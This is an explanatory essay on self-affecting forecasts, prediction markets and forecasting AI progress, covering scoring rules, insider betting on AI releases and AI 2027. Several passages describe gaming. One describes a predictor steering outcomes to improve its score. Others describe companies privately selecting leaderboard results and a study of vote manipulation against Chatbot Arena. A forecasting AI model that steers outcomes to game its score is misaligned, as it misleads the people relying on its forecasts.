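The consistent forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If the firm publishes 40%, the company takes enough precautions to reduce the chance from 60% to 40%, and the forecast is correct.

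A firm that didn't know the response function might start by publishing 60%, the chance if the company isn't alarmed, and then keep correcting its forecast. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%. When the firm revises its forecast to 30%, the company relaxes and the chance rises to 45%. Publishing 45% brings the chance down to 37.5%, and publishing 37.5% brings it up to 41.25%. Each revision overshoots, but each error is half the size of the last, so the forecasts converge on 40%.

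A consistent forecast can exist even if these revisions never reach it. If the response function were q(p) = 1 − p, then 50% would be consistent, and a forecaster who knew the function could publish it at once. A forecaster who started at 60% and kept revising would alternate between 40% and 60% forever. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani criticized Buck for reading their theorem to mean that a consistent forecast exists because the revisions converge.

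*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an election in which supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The closer the forecast is to 0% or 100%, the more it pulls the true probability towards 50%. In Chan's formula, if a candidate would have an 80% chance without any forecast, publishing 80% lowers it to about 69%, and publishing 95% lowers it to about 56%. A published forecast of about 73% would be accurate, because it would lower the chance to that same figure.

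### A forecast that fulfils itself

Now suppose that an AI safety bill has a 50% chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast. Many legislators want to be on the winning side, so the true chance moves most of the way towards whatever a respected analyst predicts. Chan calls this pattern drift. If the forecast counts for 80% of the result and the original 50% chance for the other 20%, the response function is

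q(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Solving 0.2p = 0.1 gives the consistent forecast, p = 0.5. An analyst who publishes 50% does not change the bill's chances.

An analyst who badly misjudges the bill's chance will have trouble noticing. If she publishes 90%, the true chance rises to 82%. Over many such bills, her 90% forecasts would come true 82% of the time, so she would seem only slightly overconfident even though she misjudged the original chance by 40 points. Correcting the error is also slow. If she revises each forecast to match the true chance it produced, she moves from 90% to 82%, then to about 76% and 70%, and needs 17 revisions to get within one point of 50%. The firm in the theft example, which starts 20 points away, needs five.

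Publication also changes how strongly a correct prediction supports the theory behind it. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who toss coins to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. X has a 75% chance of winning if the theory is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong. A victory for X is therefore three times as likely if the theory is right than if it is wrong, which makes it fairly good evidence for the theory. Now suppose she announces her prediction publicly and B responds by deciding to vote for X. X is then certain to win if the theory is right and has a 50% chance if it is wrong, so a victory is only twice as likely if the theory is right. Other reactions can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 a correct prediction is evidence against the theory that produced it.

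### When several forecasts would come true

Suppose several AI companies are considering a common safety standard that is worth its cost only if most of the others adopt it too. A forecast near 0 persuades nearly everyone to stay out, a forecast near 100% persuades nearly everyone to join, and in between, small changes in the forecast have large effects. An S-shaped curve has this form:

q(p) = 3p² − 2p³

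Three forecasts are consistent, at 0, 50% and 100%. The 50% forecast is unstable because near the middle of the curve, a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by about one and a half points. A forecaster who starts at 55% and keeps revising will publish about 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%. One who starts at 45% will fall by the same amount, to 2%. To stay at 50%, the forecaster would have to publish exactly that number, and readers would have to interpret it exactly as she meant it.

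*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar curve for a newspaper that predicts a bank run. The chance of a run is 8% if the newspaper announces that one is impossible, and about 95% if it announces that one is certain. The consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated revision moves a forecast below 60% to 10% and a forecast above 60% to 90%.

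In these cases, accuracy alone doesn't determine what the forecaster should publish. She can announce a 0% or 100% chance that companies will adopt the safety standard and be right either way, and her choice helps decide whether they adopt it. She can't claim to be only reporting the facts, because there is no fact about the standard's chances until people have heard from somebody.

Palacio-Vera connects such cases to the kinds of people involved. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In Palacio-Vera's model, when nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct forecast in private, so the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. When there are many hermits, the main obstacle is knowing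 enough to get the private forecast right, much as it is for a weather-like question.

A forecaster who cares only about her score may also be tempted to steer the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or getting better at predicting the world as it is, from steering, or using predictions to make the world easier to predict. With the safety bill, the consistent forecast of 50% earns an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the analyst announces 100% instead, the bill has a 90% chance of passing and her expected score improves to 0.10. Announcing 0% would give her the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a consistent one, even when only one consistent forecast exists.

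### A pause with no consistent forecast

The 1954 theorem requires that the response to a forecast have no jumps, but officials often act only when a risk crosses a threshold. Suppose a new AI model has a 4% risk of causing a serious accident if its developer deploys it and a 0.5% risk if a regulator pauses it. The regulator orders a pause whenever the published risk exceeds 2%.

If the forecaster publishes 4%, the regulator pauses the model and the risk is 0.5%. If she then publishes 0.5%, the developer goes ahead and the risk is 4%. The regulator pauses the model only when the forecast is above 2%, so every forecast up to 2% is too low and every forecast above 2% is too high. No forecast matches the risk that results from publishing it. On the pencil drawing, the line starts above the diagonal and drops below it at 2% without touching it.

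Whether a consistent forecast exists here depends on how much the forecaster knows about the regulator. Suppose she thinks the limit could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, with every value equally likely. Then the chance of a pause rises smoothly from 0 at a published risk of 1% to 100% at 3%, and the theorem applies again. The consistent forecast is 2.09%. Publishing it gives a 54.5% chance of a pause, and the average of the 0.5% risk with a pause and the 4% risk without one, weighted by those chances, is 2.09%.

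She wouldn't reach 2.09% by trial and error. If she started at 2% and kept revising, she would publish 2.25%, 1.81%, 2.58%, 1.24% and 3.58%, and then alternate between 0.5% and 4%. A forecast of 2.09% also wouldn't be much use to the regulator, who needs to know how dangerous the model is if deployed. The forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing conditional forecasts of 4% if the developer deploys the model and 0.5% if the regulator pauses it.

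### When repeated revision works

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, worked out when revision leads to a consistent forecast. They studied machine-learning systems whose owners regularly retrain them on recent data. If a bank's model affects who defaults, each version of the model changes the data the bank uses to train the next one. They called this performative prediction. A model is "performatively stable" if training on the data it helped produce gives the same model. This is the counterpart of a consistent forecast.

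They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the world, ε, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Training minimizes a measure of error, and γ and β describe the shape of that measure. A high γ means error rises steeply away from the best model, so a given set of data identifies that model clearly. A high β means a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. If people react so strongly that it is 1 or more, the distance may not shrink.

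If a forecaster publishes one probability and scores it by squared error, γ and β are equal. The condition then requires the slope of the response function to stay between −1 and 1, so that a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than one point.

| Example | Steepest slope | Result of repeated revision |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, 0.6 − 0.5p | −0.5 | Converges to 40%, overshooting each time |
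| Safety bill, 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.8 | Converges slowly to 50% |
| Safety standard, 3p² − 2p³ | 1.5 | Ends at 0 or 100%, depending on the start |
| Pause with an uncertain limit | −1.75 | Ends up alternating between 0.5% and 4% |
| Pause above exactly 2% | A jump | Alternates between 0.5% and 4% |

The proof also requires the error measure to be smooth and sufficiently curved. The four researchers constructed examples in which dropping any one of the conditions makes retraining cycle without settling. In one example, which closely resembles the pause, the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, so the forecaster alternates between 1 and 0.

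### Calibrated but useless

Regulators are not the only people who commonly act on thresholds. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed line. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that calibrated forecasts are possible however people react to them, even if their reactions change abruptly at many thresholds, provided the forecaster can choose her number partly at random and has many cases to learn from.

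The proof uses methods designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that will embarrass the forecaster most. In one such method, the forecaster adds up her past errors for each number she might publish next, giving more weight to errors on similar cases and similar numbers. She then picks a number at which the errors cancel out. This keeps her calibrated against an opponent, so it also works with ordinary readers, however they respond. After n rounds, she keeps the forecasting rule from every round and applies one of them at random to each new case. Her calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so she needs about four times as many cases to halve it.

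Perdomo's second result is less encouraging. Suppose the true chance of an event is always one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. No single forecast can match the chance it produces. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it will be calibrated, since the event happens half the time. Her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, because they are practically the same whether or not the event happens. Her Brier score is 0.25, the worst expected score for any fixed forecast on this question. If she had always published 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and her score would have been 0.01.

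The same method works for the regulator with the 2% limit, if the forecaster has a long series of similar models to assess. She can publish 2% for three models in seven, chosen at random, and 2.01% for the rest. Her random choice in effect decides which models the regulator pauses. The regulator allows the first group, which then carry a 4% risk each, and pauses the others, which then carry a 0.5% risk each. The average risk is 2%, so her forecasts of "about 2%" are almost perfectly calibrated, although none of the models carries a 2% risk.

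## Allowing for people who trade on forecasts or set policy by them

People who compare a question to a market may be worried about any of three problems. Competitors may already have used every useful forecast. Prices may change the business whose value they measure. Officials may read the forecast and prevent what it predicts. The last two problems change the outcome, while competition only makes other forecasters hard to beat.

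### Competition for an edge

Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of roughly 80%. Some of Kalshi's contracts are about the weather. Suppose it rains on 30% of spring days in a certain city, and a meteorologist calculates an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. If a contract on rain tomorrow costs 30 cents, she can expect to make 50 cents on each one. But other traders have the same satellite data, and they buy until the price is near 80 cents and the profit is gone. Her forecast is still far better than the base rate but no better than the price, even though none of the traders can affect the rain.

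Under the efficient-market hypothesis, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, prices immediately incorporate all available information. Economists disagree about how much "all" should cover. An employee with secret information can still profit from it if prices reflect only public information, but not if they reflect private information too.

A price can be efficient without being accurate. A contract on whether a large earthquake will hit Tokyo next Tuesday might stay at the base rate until the shaking starts, and that price would be efficient because nobody has better information.

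### Who pays for the research

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a contradiction in the efficient-market hypothesis. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody would earn back what they spent on it, so people would stop doing it. But then prices couldn't reflect what the research would have discovered.

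Suppose it costs $1,000 in time and interviews to work out whether an AI company will release a model by June, and each researcher can afford to buy 10,000 contracts. If nobody does the research, the price is wrong by 20 cents on average, and the first person to do it makes $2,000 from trading. As more people do the same, their trades reduce the error. At 10 cents the research only breaks even, so nobody else does it and the price stays about 10 cents wrong. This is what Grossman and Stiglitz meant by "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their model, prices also move for unrelated reasons. Otherwise outsiders could infer from the price what the researchers had learned, without paying for it.

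So cheaper research should make prices more accurate and harder to beat. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. If $8 bought the research in the example above, a gap of less than a tenth of a cent would cover it, and trading fees would matter more than the cost of research. But that research still wouldn't include what only the company's staff know.

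### AI systems that trade

At a prediction-market conference in June 2026, the founder of a forecasting start-up told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks on average. Alexander believes both this claim and that of another founder, who reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell, and beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

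These founders are describing their own products, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. They also weren't talking specifically about bets on AI. Nobody could sustain the first founder's rate of growth for long, since a trader with millions of dollars soon runs out of people willing to take the other side at a good price.

Models had much less success in *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on their own on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models started trading in February and could search the whole site for good bets, they lost only 1.1% on average. The models that did more research did no better.

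The two accounts are compatible. Zhang and colleagues gave the models only basic tools, such as web search and note-taking, to test the models themselves, while the start-ups build elaborate research procedures around similar models. Traders on a prediction market also win money only from each other, so as a group they lose whatever they pay in fees. A few AI systems can make a lot of money from slower traders, but if everybody used equally good systems, the profits would mostly disappear.

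### When prices change the business

The investor George Soros used the word "reflexivity" for a loop in which investors' beliefs move prices, prices change the underlying business, and the changed business seems to confirm the beliefs. His best example comes from a 1970 note, reprinted in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), on mortgage trusts, which raised money from shareholders and lent it to builders.

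Suppose a trust with 100 shares lends $1,000 at 12%, so it earns $1.20 per share. Enthusiastic investors pay $20 for a share with only $10 of assets behind it. The trust sells 50 new shares at that price and lends the extra $1,000 at the same rate. It now earns $240 on 150 shares, or $1.60 each, a third more than before, though it is no better at lending. Investors who mistake this for skill bid the price up further, and the trust sells more shares. If the price ever drops to the value of the assets behind each share, selling new shares no longer raises earnings per share, so growth stops and disappointed investors sell.

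Many economists think Soros's argument contains little that is new. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani analysed forecasts that change their own outcomes, and later "rational expectations" models assumed that people allow for the effects of everybody's expectations when they form their own. Soros's real disagreement with these models is over whether people do this correctly. He thought they usually don't, and that their mistakes can reinforce themselves for years.

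A more serious objection is that Soros's theory doesn't predict when a boom will turn. It attributes rising prices to the loop feeding itself and falling prices to the loop reversing, so it fits any price chart after the fact and is a poor forecasting tool. But the mortgage trust's arithmetic holds regardless of the wider theory, and something similar could happen with AI.

### From AI share prices to computing power

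An AI developer that spends more than it earns has to raise the difference from investors. Suppose a developer has a billion shares and needs $10 billion for a data centre. At $100 a share it sells 100 million new shares, and the existing owners keep 91% of the company. At $50 it has to sell 200 million, and they keep 83%. They might reasonably decide to build something smaller. With less computing power the company trains weaker models and earns less, which seems to justify the lower price. If investors expect large profits, the effects are reversed. Revenue forecasts also feed back into what the company earns, because lenders rely on them.

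Any of these links can be weak. A company with large profits from advertising or software can build data centres without selling shares. Construction takes years, so this month's price may come too late to matter. And if a company is waiting for a grid connection, cheaper funding won't make it arrive sooner.

Good evidence links share prices to investment among companies that need outside money. *When Does the Market Matter?* (Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler, 2003) ranked American companies by how much they depended on selling shares. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. The study covered ordinary companies long before the AI boom, so the ratio may not carry over, but the finding suggests that the AI companies to watch are those that depend most on selling shares.

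After a sharp fall in AI shares, it would be hard to tell whether the lower prices had caused any later drop in spending. Suppose AI shares lost a quarter of their value one autumn, and developers spent less on data centres the following year. The lower prices may have made it too expensive to raise money. But investors may also have sold because they expected weaker demand for AI or stricter rules on construction. If they were right, spending would have dropped anyway. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare companies that face the same demand and rules but differ in how much outside money they need. If those that need more cut back more, that would suggest that the lower share prices contributed to the cuts.

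I infer from the steps above that the amount of computing power developers will have in 2028 is mildly reflexive, since it depends partly on what investors believe. It is still a weather-like question for a forecaster whom investors don't follow.

### Policy that reads forecasts

In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low in years when inflation was high. Some economists concluded that governments could raise employment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect prices to rise faster, they set wages to match, and the extra jobs disappear. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalized the point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, and his argument is now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data depends on how people expected the government to behave, so it may no longer hold once the government bases policy on it.

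The same could happen with AI regulation. Suppose companies voluntarily report about 20 dangerous failures a year to an agency that only files the reports, and the number of reports predicts serious accidents. The agency therefore bans any product with more than three reports. Companies then report fewer failures, and the number no longer predicts serious accidents.

Central banks have studied a closely related problem because they read economic forecasts and act on them. A 2023 post on Econlib, an economics website, calls it the "circularity problem". An economist predicts a recession, the US Federal Reserve notices, and it cuts interest rates to prevent one. This would make forecasting difficult even if markets failed to use all the available information. Under the gold standard, nobody offset changes in the economy this way, so an economist who heard about the discovery of gold in California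 could have predicted faster growth in 1849. The post concludes that we should expect to be worse at economic forecasting today than 120 years ago.

A central bank that offsets most shocks makes inflation vary less, so forecasters' errors may shrink even as they lose their advantage over a simple baseline. James Stock and Mark Watson found this pattern in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). From the mid-1980s, forecasts of American inflation had smaller errors than before, but it became much harder to improve on a simple rule based on past inflation. Better monetary policy is one possible reason.

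A reader pointed out under the post that an outside economist can also include the Federal Reserve's likely reaction in her forecast. Her forecast is circular only if the Fed relies on forecasts like hers.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford, examines some economists' proposal that central banks adjust interest rates until private forecasters predict inflation at the target. Suppose the target is 2%, and an oil shock will push inflation to 5% unless the bank acts. If forecasters trust the bank to act, they predict 2%, but the bank takes that forecast to mean it doesn't need to act, and inflation reaches 5%. If they predict 5% instead, the bank acts and inflation stays at 2%, so that forecast is wrong too.

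Bernanke and Woodford proved that when a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no set of expectations that would turn out correct, and that when it targets them more loosely, there are often several. They concluded that private forecasts can help a central bank, but it also needs its own model of the economy. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator that planned its inspections around a forecasting site's predictions would still have to test the AI models itself.

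The effect of forecasts on outcomes also matters when we judge forecasters after a disaster. When critics asked why economists hadn't foreseen the financial crisis of 2008, Lucas answered that, according to economic theory, such crises can't be predicted. This is partly right, because officials may well prevent a crisis they see coming, so the crises that happen are mostly ones they missed or didn't believe in. But it is a poor excuse for missing the weaknesses beneath a crisis, because economists can measure how much banks have borrowed without knowing when the banks will fail.

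### Why a price stops revealing a danger

Market prices are forecasts too, and officials use them. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies what happens when people use a company's share price to decide whether to step in. Goldstein gives three examples in an earlier summary: a board that dismisses a chief executive after the share price falls, activist shareholders who target cheap companies, and bank supervisors.

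Suppose traders know how good a bank's loans are, but its supervisor doesn't. Without support, a share could be worth anything from $0 to $100. The supervisor can provide support that adds $20 to each share's value, and she wants to do so only if a share would otherwise be worth less than $50.

1. If nobody expects her to act, a weak bank trades at $40 and a sound one at $60. She can tell them apart by their prices.
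2. She starts to support banks that trade below $50.
3. Traders learn to expect this. They know that the weak bank will get $20 of support, so they pay $60 for its shares.
4. Both banks now trade at $60, and she can't tell which of them needs help.
5. If she therefore helps neither, the weak bank's shares are worth only $40 again. Traders see this and the price drops, which prompts her to step in, and the argument returns to step 3.

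The supervisor loses the signal because traders expect her to use it well. Prices are also most ambiguous where she most needs guidance. A bank worth $10 without support trades at $30 with it, which is still low enough to show that it is in trouble. But banks worth between $30 and $50 without support trade between $50 and $70 with it, the same range as many sound banks.

The two possibilities at any ambiguous price are $20 apart, so she can tell which is true if she has her own estimate that is always within $10 of the truth. Bond and colleagues call the two sources of information complementary, because the market's is useful only to someone who already knows a good deal. In an early abstract, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott also say that the type of security matters, and that supervising banks by their market prices is feasible only if the supervisor's information isn't too far behind the market's.

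Officials' reactions can also discourage the research that would expose a danger. Bond and Goldstein (2009) showed in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if the government learns from the price. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $70 and an investor discovers that they are worth $40. She can borrow shares, sell them at $70 and buy them back later at $40, making $30 on each. But if her selling alerts the supervisor, who then supports the bank and raises the shares' value to $60, she makes only $10. If the research cost her $15 a share, she would have done better not to do it, and the supervisor would not have learned of the problem.

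Applied to AI, the argument implies that a low market price for an accident does not show that officials can safely do nothing. Suppose a prediction market asks whether a new model will cause a serious accident this year. A dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing one if nobody acts and a 5% chance if officials restrict it, while a harmless model has a 5% chance either way. If traders trust officials to restrict the dangerous model, a contract on either model costs about 5 cents. An official who took that price to mean there was no need to act would be making the mistake in step 5.

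### Bets on AI releases and the people who know the date

Traders on Polymarket regularly bet on when AI companies will release new models. Companies are unlikely to move a major release because of the market's prices, so most bettors can treat the release date like the weather. But some of the people they bet against may work at the company.

In December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI later fired an employee over prediction-market trades, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

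The same article cites an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In one case, described in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, one or more people opened 13 new accounts in the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser and bet $309,486 on the launch date. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and large bets. These are good reasons for suspicion, but some outsiders who guessed well would show them too.

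American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over prediction markets, though the one below doesn't concern AI releases. In April 2026 they charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

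In May the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He allegedly used an internal data tool to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, including on who would be Google's most-searched person of the year, and made about $1.2 million. It was the first such charge against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

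Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the bets weren't financial instruments under American commodities law, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The charges are allegations. If the first argument succeeds, many other bets could also fall outside that law.

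Nobody knows how common insider trading is in AI markets. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to measure leaks by calculating the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the news was public. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the announcement and settles at $1, half the movement came early, so the score is 0.5. He could compute a score for only 88 of 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events, and only 12 of those scores were stable when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Of 32 contracts already linked to insider trading, he could score only one, and its score was 0.012, which indicates almost no leak.

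Contracts of the form "Will this happen by 30 June?" lose value as time passes. If a company hasn't released its model by the end of May, the price may fall from 60 to 40 cents just because there is less time left. An outsider could mistake this for bad news from somebody at the company. According to Nechepurenko, 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts with such deadlines, which are also the usual form for contracts on AI releases.

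Insiders' trades make prices more accurate in the short run. But by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, they also drive out everyone else, because an outsider who spends $1,000 on research can't expect to earn it back by trading against someone who has seen the release schedule.

Some insiders can control the outcome as well as profit from knowing it. For example, a manager who can postpone a launch by a week can bet against the deadline and then miss it. None of the cases above involves such a manager. I expect this kind of manipulation to affect minor products and details of timing first, because the sums at stake in most AI markets are small compared with the value of a major release.

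### Bets on company rankings

Other contracts are bets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. They are usually settled by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Small details in the rules can decide the winner. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of* lists a contract for November 2025 that used the scores at noon, Eastern Time, on the last day of the month, with "style control", which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of the answers, turned off. The October contract in Struct's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31* used scores with style control turned on. Both contracts broke ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI in a tie.

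A forecaster could therefore understand AI progress very well and still lose the bet. The companies also influence their own rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Scores partly reflect luck, so the best of twenty versions will usually look better than it is. Employees who see the private results also know roughly where their company will rank before anyone else.

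Voters can affect the ranking too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed in an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. An attacker could identify which model had written an anonymous answer with over 95% accuracy, and so vote for or against that model every time. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add protections. Traders exchanged $514,000 on the xAI contract, so someone might have had a financial reason to cast a thousand votes.

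Many of these markets are too thinly traded for their prices to mean much. The Microsoft contract attracted 135 traders and $59,000. A contract in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* had $95,000 of trading in total but only $38 in the previous 24 hours. When trading is that light, the price may be days out of date, and someone who wants a headline about AI progress can move it with very little money.

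## Forecasting AI capabilities and computing power

Developers improve their AI models by training them with more computing power and by finding better ways to use it. Forecasters try to predict how much computing power developers will have and how capable the resulting models will be. They track capability through training loss (how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen), scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and "time horizons" (the length of tasks a model can complete). They also forecast developers' revenue and when AI will do nearly all work as well as people.

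Investors, executives and researchers read these forecasts and can affect all of the outcomes, but they have more time to act on some than on others.

### One year and ten years

Most of the computers that will train next year's models already exist or are on order. Suppose a widely believed forecast of fast progress leads investors to pay for 10% more growth in computing power every year, and a new data centre takes two years to build. After one year, the forecast has not changed the amount of computing power. After three years, the world has 10% more than it would otherwise have had, and after ten years it has more than twice as much.

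A single company can increase its computing power faster than the world can, because it can rent computers that others would have used. Renting raises the company's share but not the world's total, so a question about one developer's computing power next December is more reflexive than the same question about the whole world. Companies can also slow down much faster than they can speed up, since a manager can postpone a training run in an afternoon.

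The verdicts below are inferences from the five checks, not published findings.

| Quantity | Response to forecasts over one year | Response over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| World computing power | Very weak, because construction takes too long | Strong, because investors pay for the growth they expect |
| Training loss | Weak, because developers have already planned most runs | Moderate, through computing power and hiring |
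| Benchmark scores | Weak, though developers can train for a famous test | Hard to say, since few benchmarks last that long |
| Time horizons | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate, through computing power and hiring |
| Revenue | Weak, because customers mostly pay for what already works | Strong, as businesses reorganise around what they expect AI to do |
| Date of human-level AI | Very weak if the date is next year | Strong, through investment and regulation |

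### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmap

Computer chips are the best-known case of a technology trend that people kept up partly by planning for it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 components. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers stayed close to that pace for decades.

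A chip factory needs equipment and materials from many suppliers, who all have to be ready at about the same time. A company that makes machines for printing circuits gains little by finishing two years before the makers of the light-sensitive coatings, and it loses customers by finishing two years after them. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry published a roadmap showing which circuit sizes suppliers should prepare for and when. It later became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, whose tables marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach. Moore himself came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

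A shared schedule can also speed up a trend. If each company knows the date its rivals are planning for, it has a reason to aim for a slightly earlier one. In the late 1990s, the chip industry shortened the time between generations from about three years to two.

But planning can't explain the whole trend, because chips had been improving rapidly for more than twenty-five years before the first roadmap appeared. A more ambitious target could also bring progress forward only while engineers had ways to achieve it. The 2001 edition of the roadmap expected processors to run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but faster chips grew too hot, and most stayed below 4 gigahertz.

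AI developers have no common roadmap with agreed dates, but chipmakers, power companies and investors look at the same charts of past growth. If they all plan for the same growth rate, each has more reason to expect the others to be ready.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

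Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
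| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

All five median forecasts beat an assumption of no change, but that is a weak baseline for benchmarks, and some of the starting scores were already out of date. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the top score on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%. A forecast of no change from that score would have been off by 9 points, and the median forecast was off by 7.

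The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written and found that some hadn't extended the existing trend. Many thought developers would avoid reporting a high score because it would be taken as evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks. High scores came out anyway. These respondents were predicting a reaction to the scores, not to a forecast, but people can overestimate reactions to forecasts in the same way, because it is much easier to think of a reason why a company would react than to know whether it will.

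Respondents made a similar mistake on SWE-Bench Verified. Some pointed out that developers train their models specifically to do well on it. Epoch AI agrees and adds that some people are employed to raise the score, but the median forecast was still too high. The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the same thing happens with the time horizons described below. Only 14 tasks fell in one important range of lengths, so solving one or two more could raise a model's measured horizon considerably. Most of the 14 tested hacking or machine learning, which developers were already working on for their own reasons. They would do this work even if nobody forecast the results, so efforts to raise benchmark scores are mostly an ordinary cause that a forecaster should include.

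The respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

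Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. About 0.45% of Americans had been naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that 2% would, but about 0.6% did, so assuming no change would have been far more accurate on this question.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming much more capable than people. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Treating every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by subject first, gives 75%.

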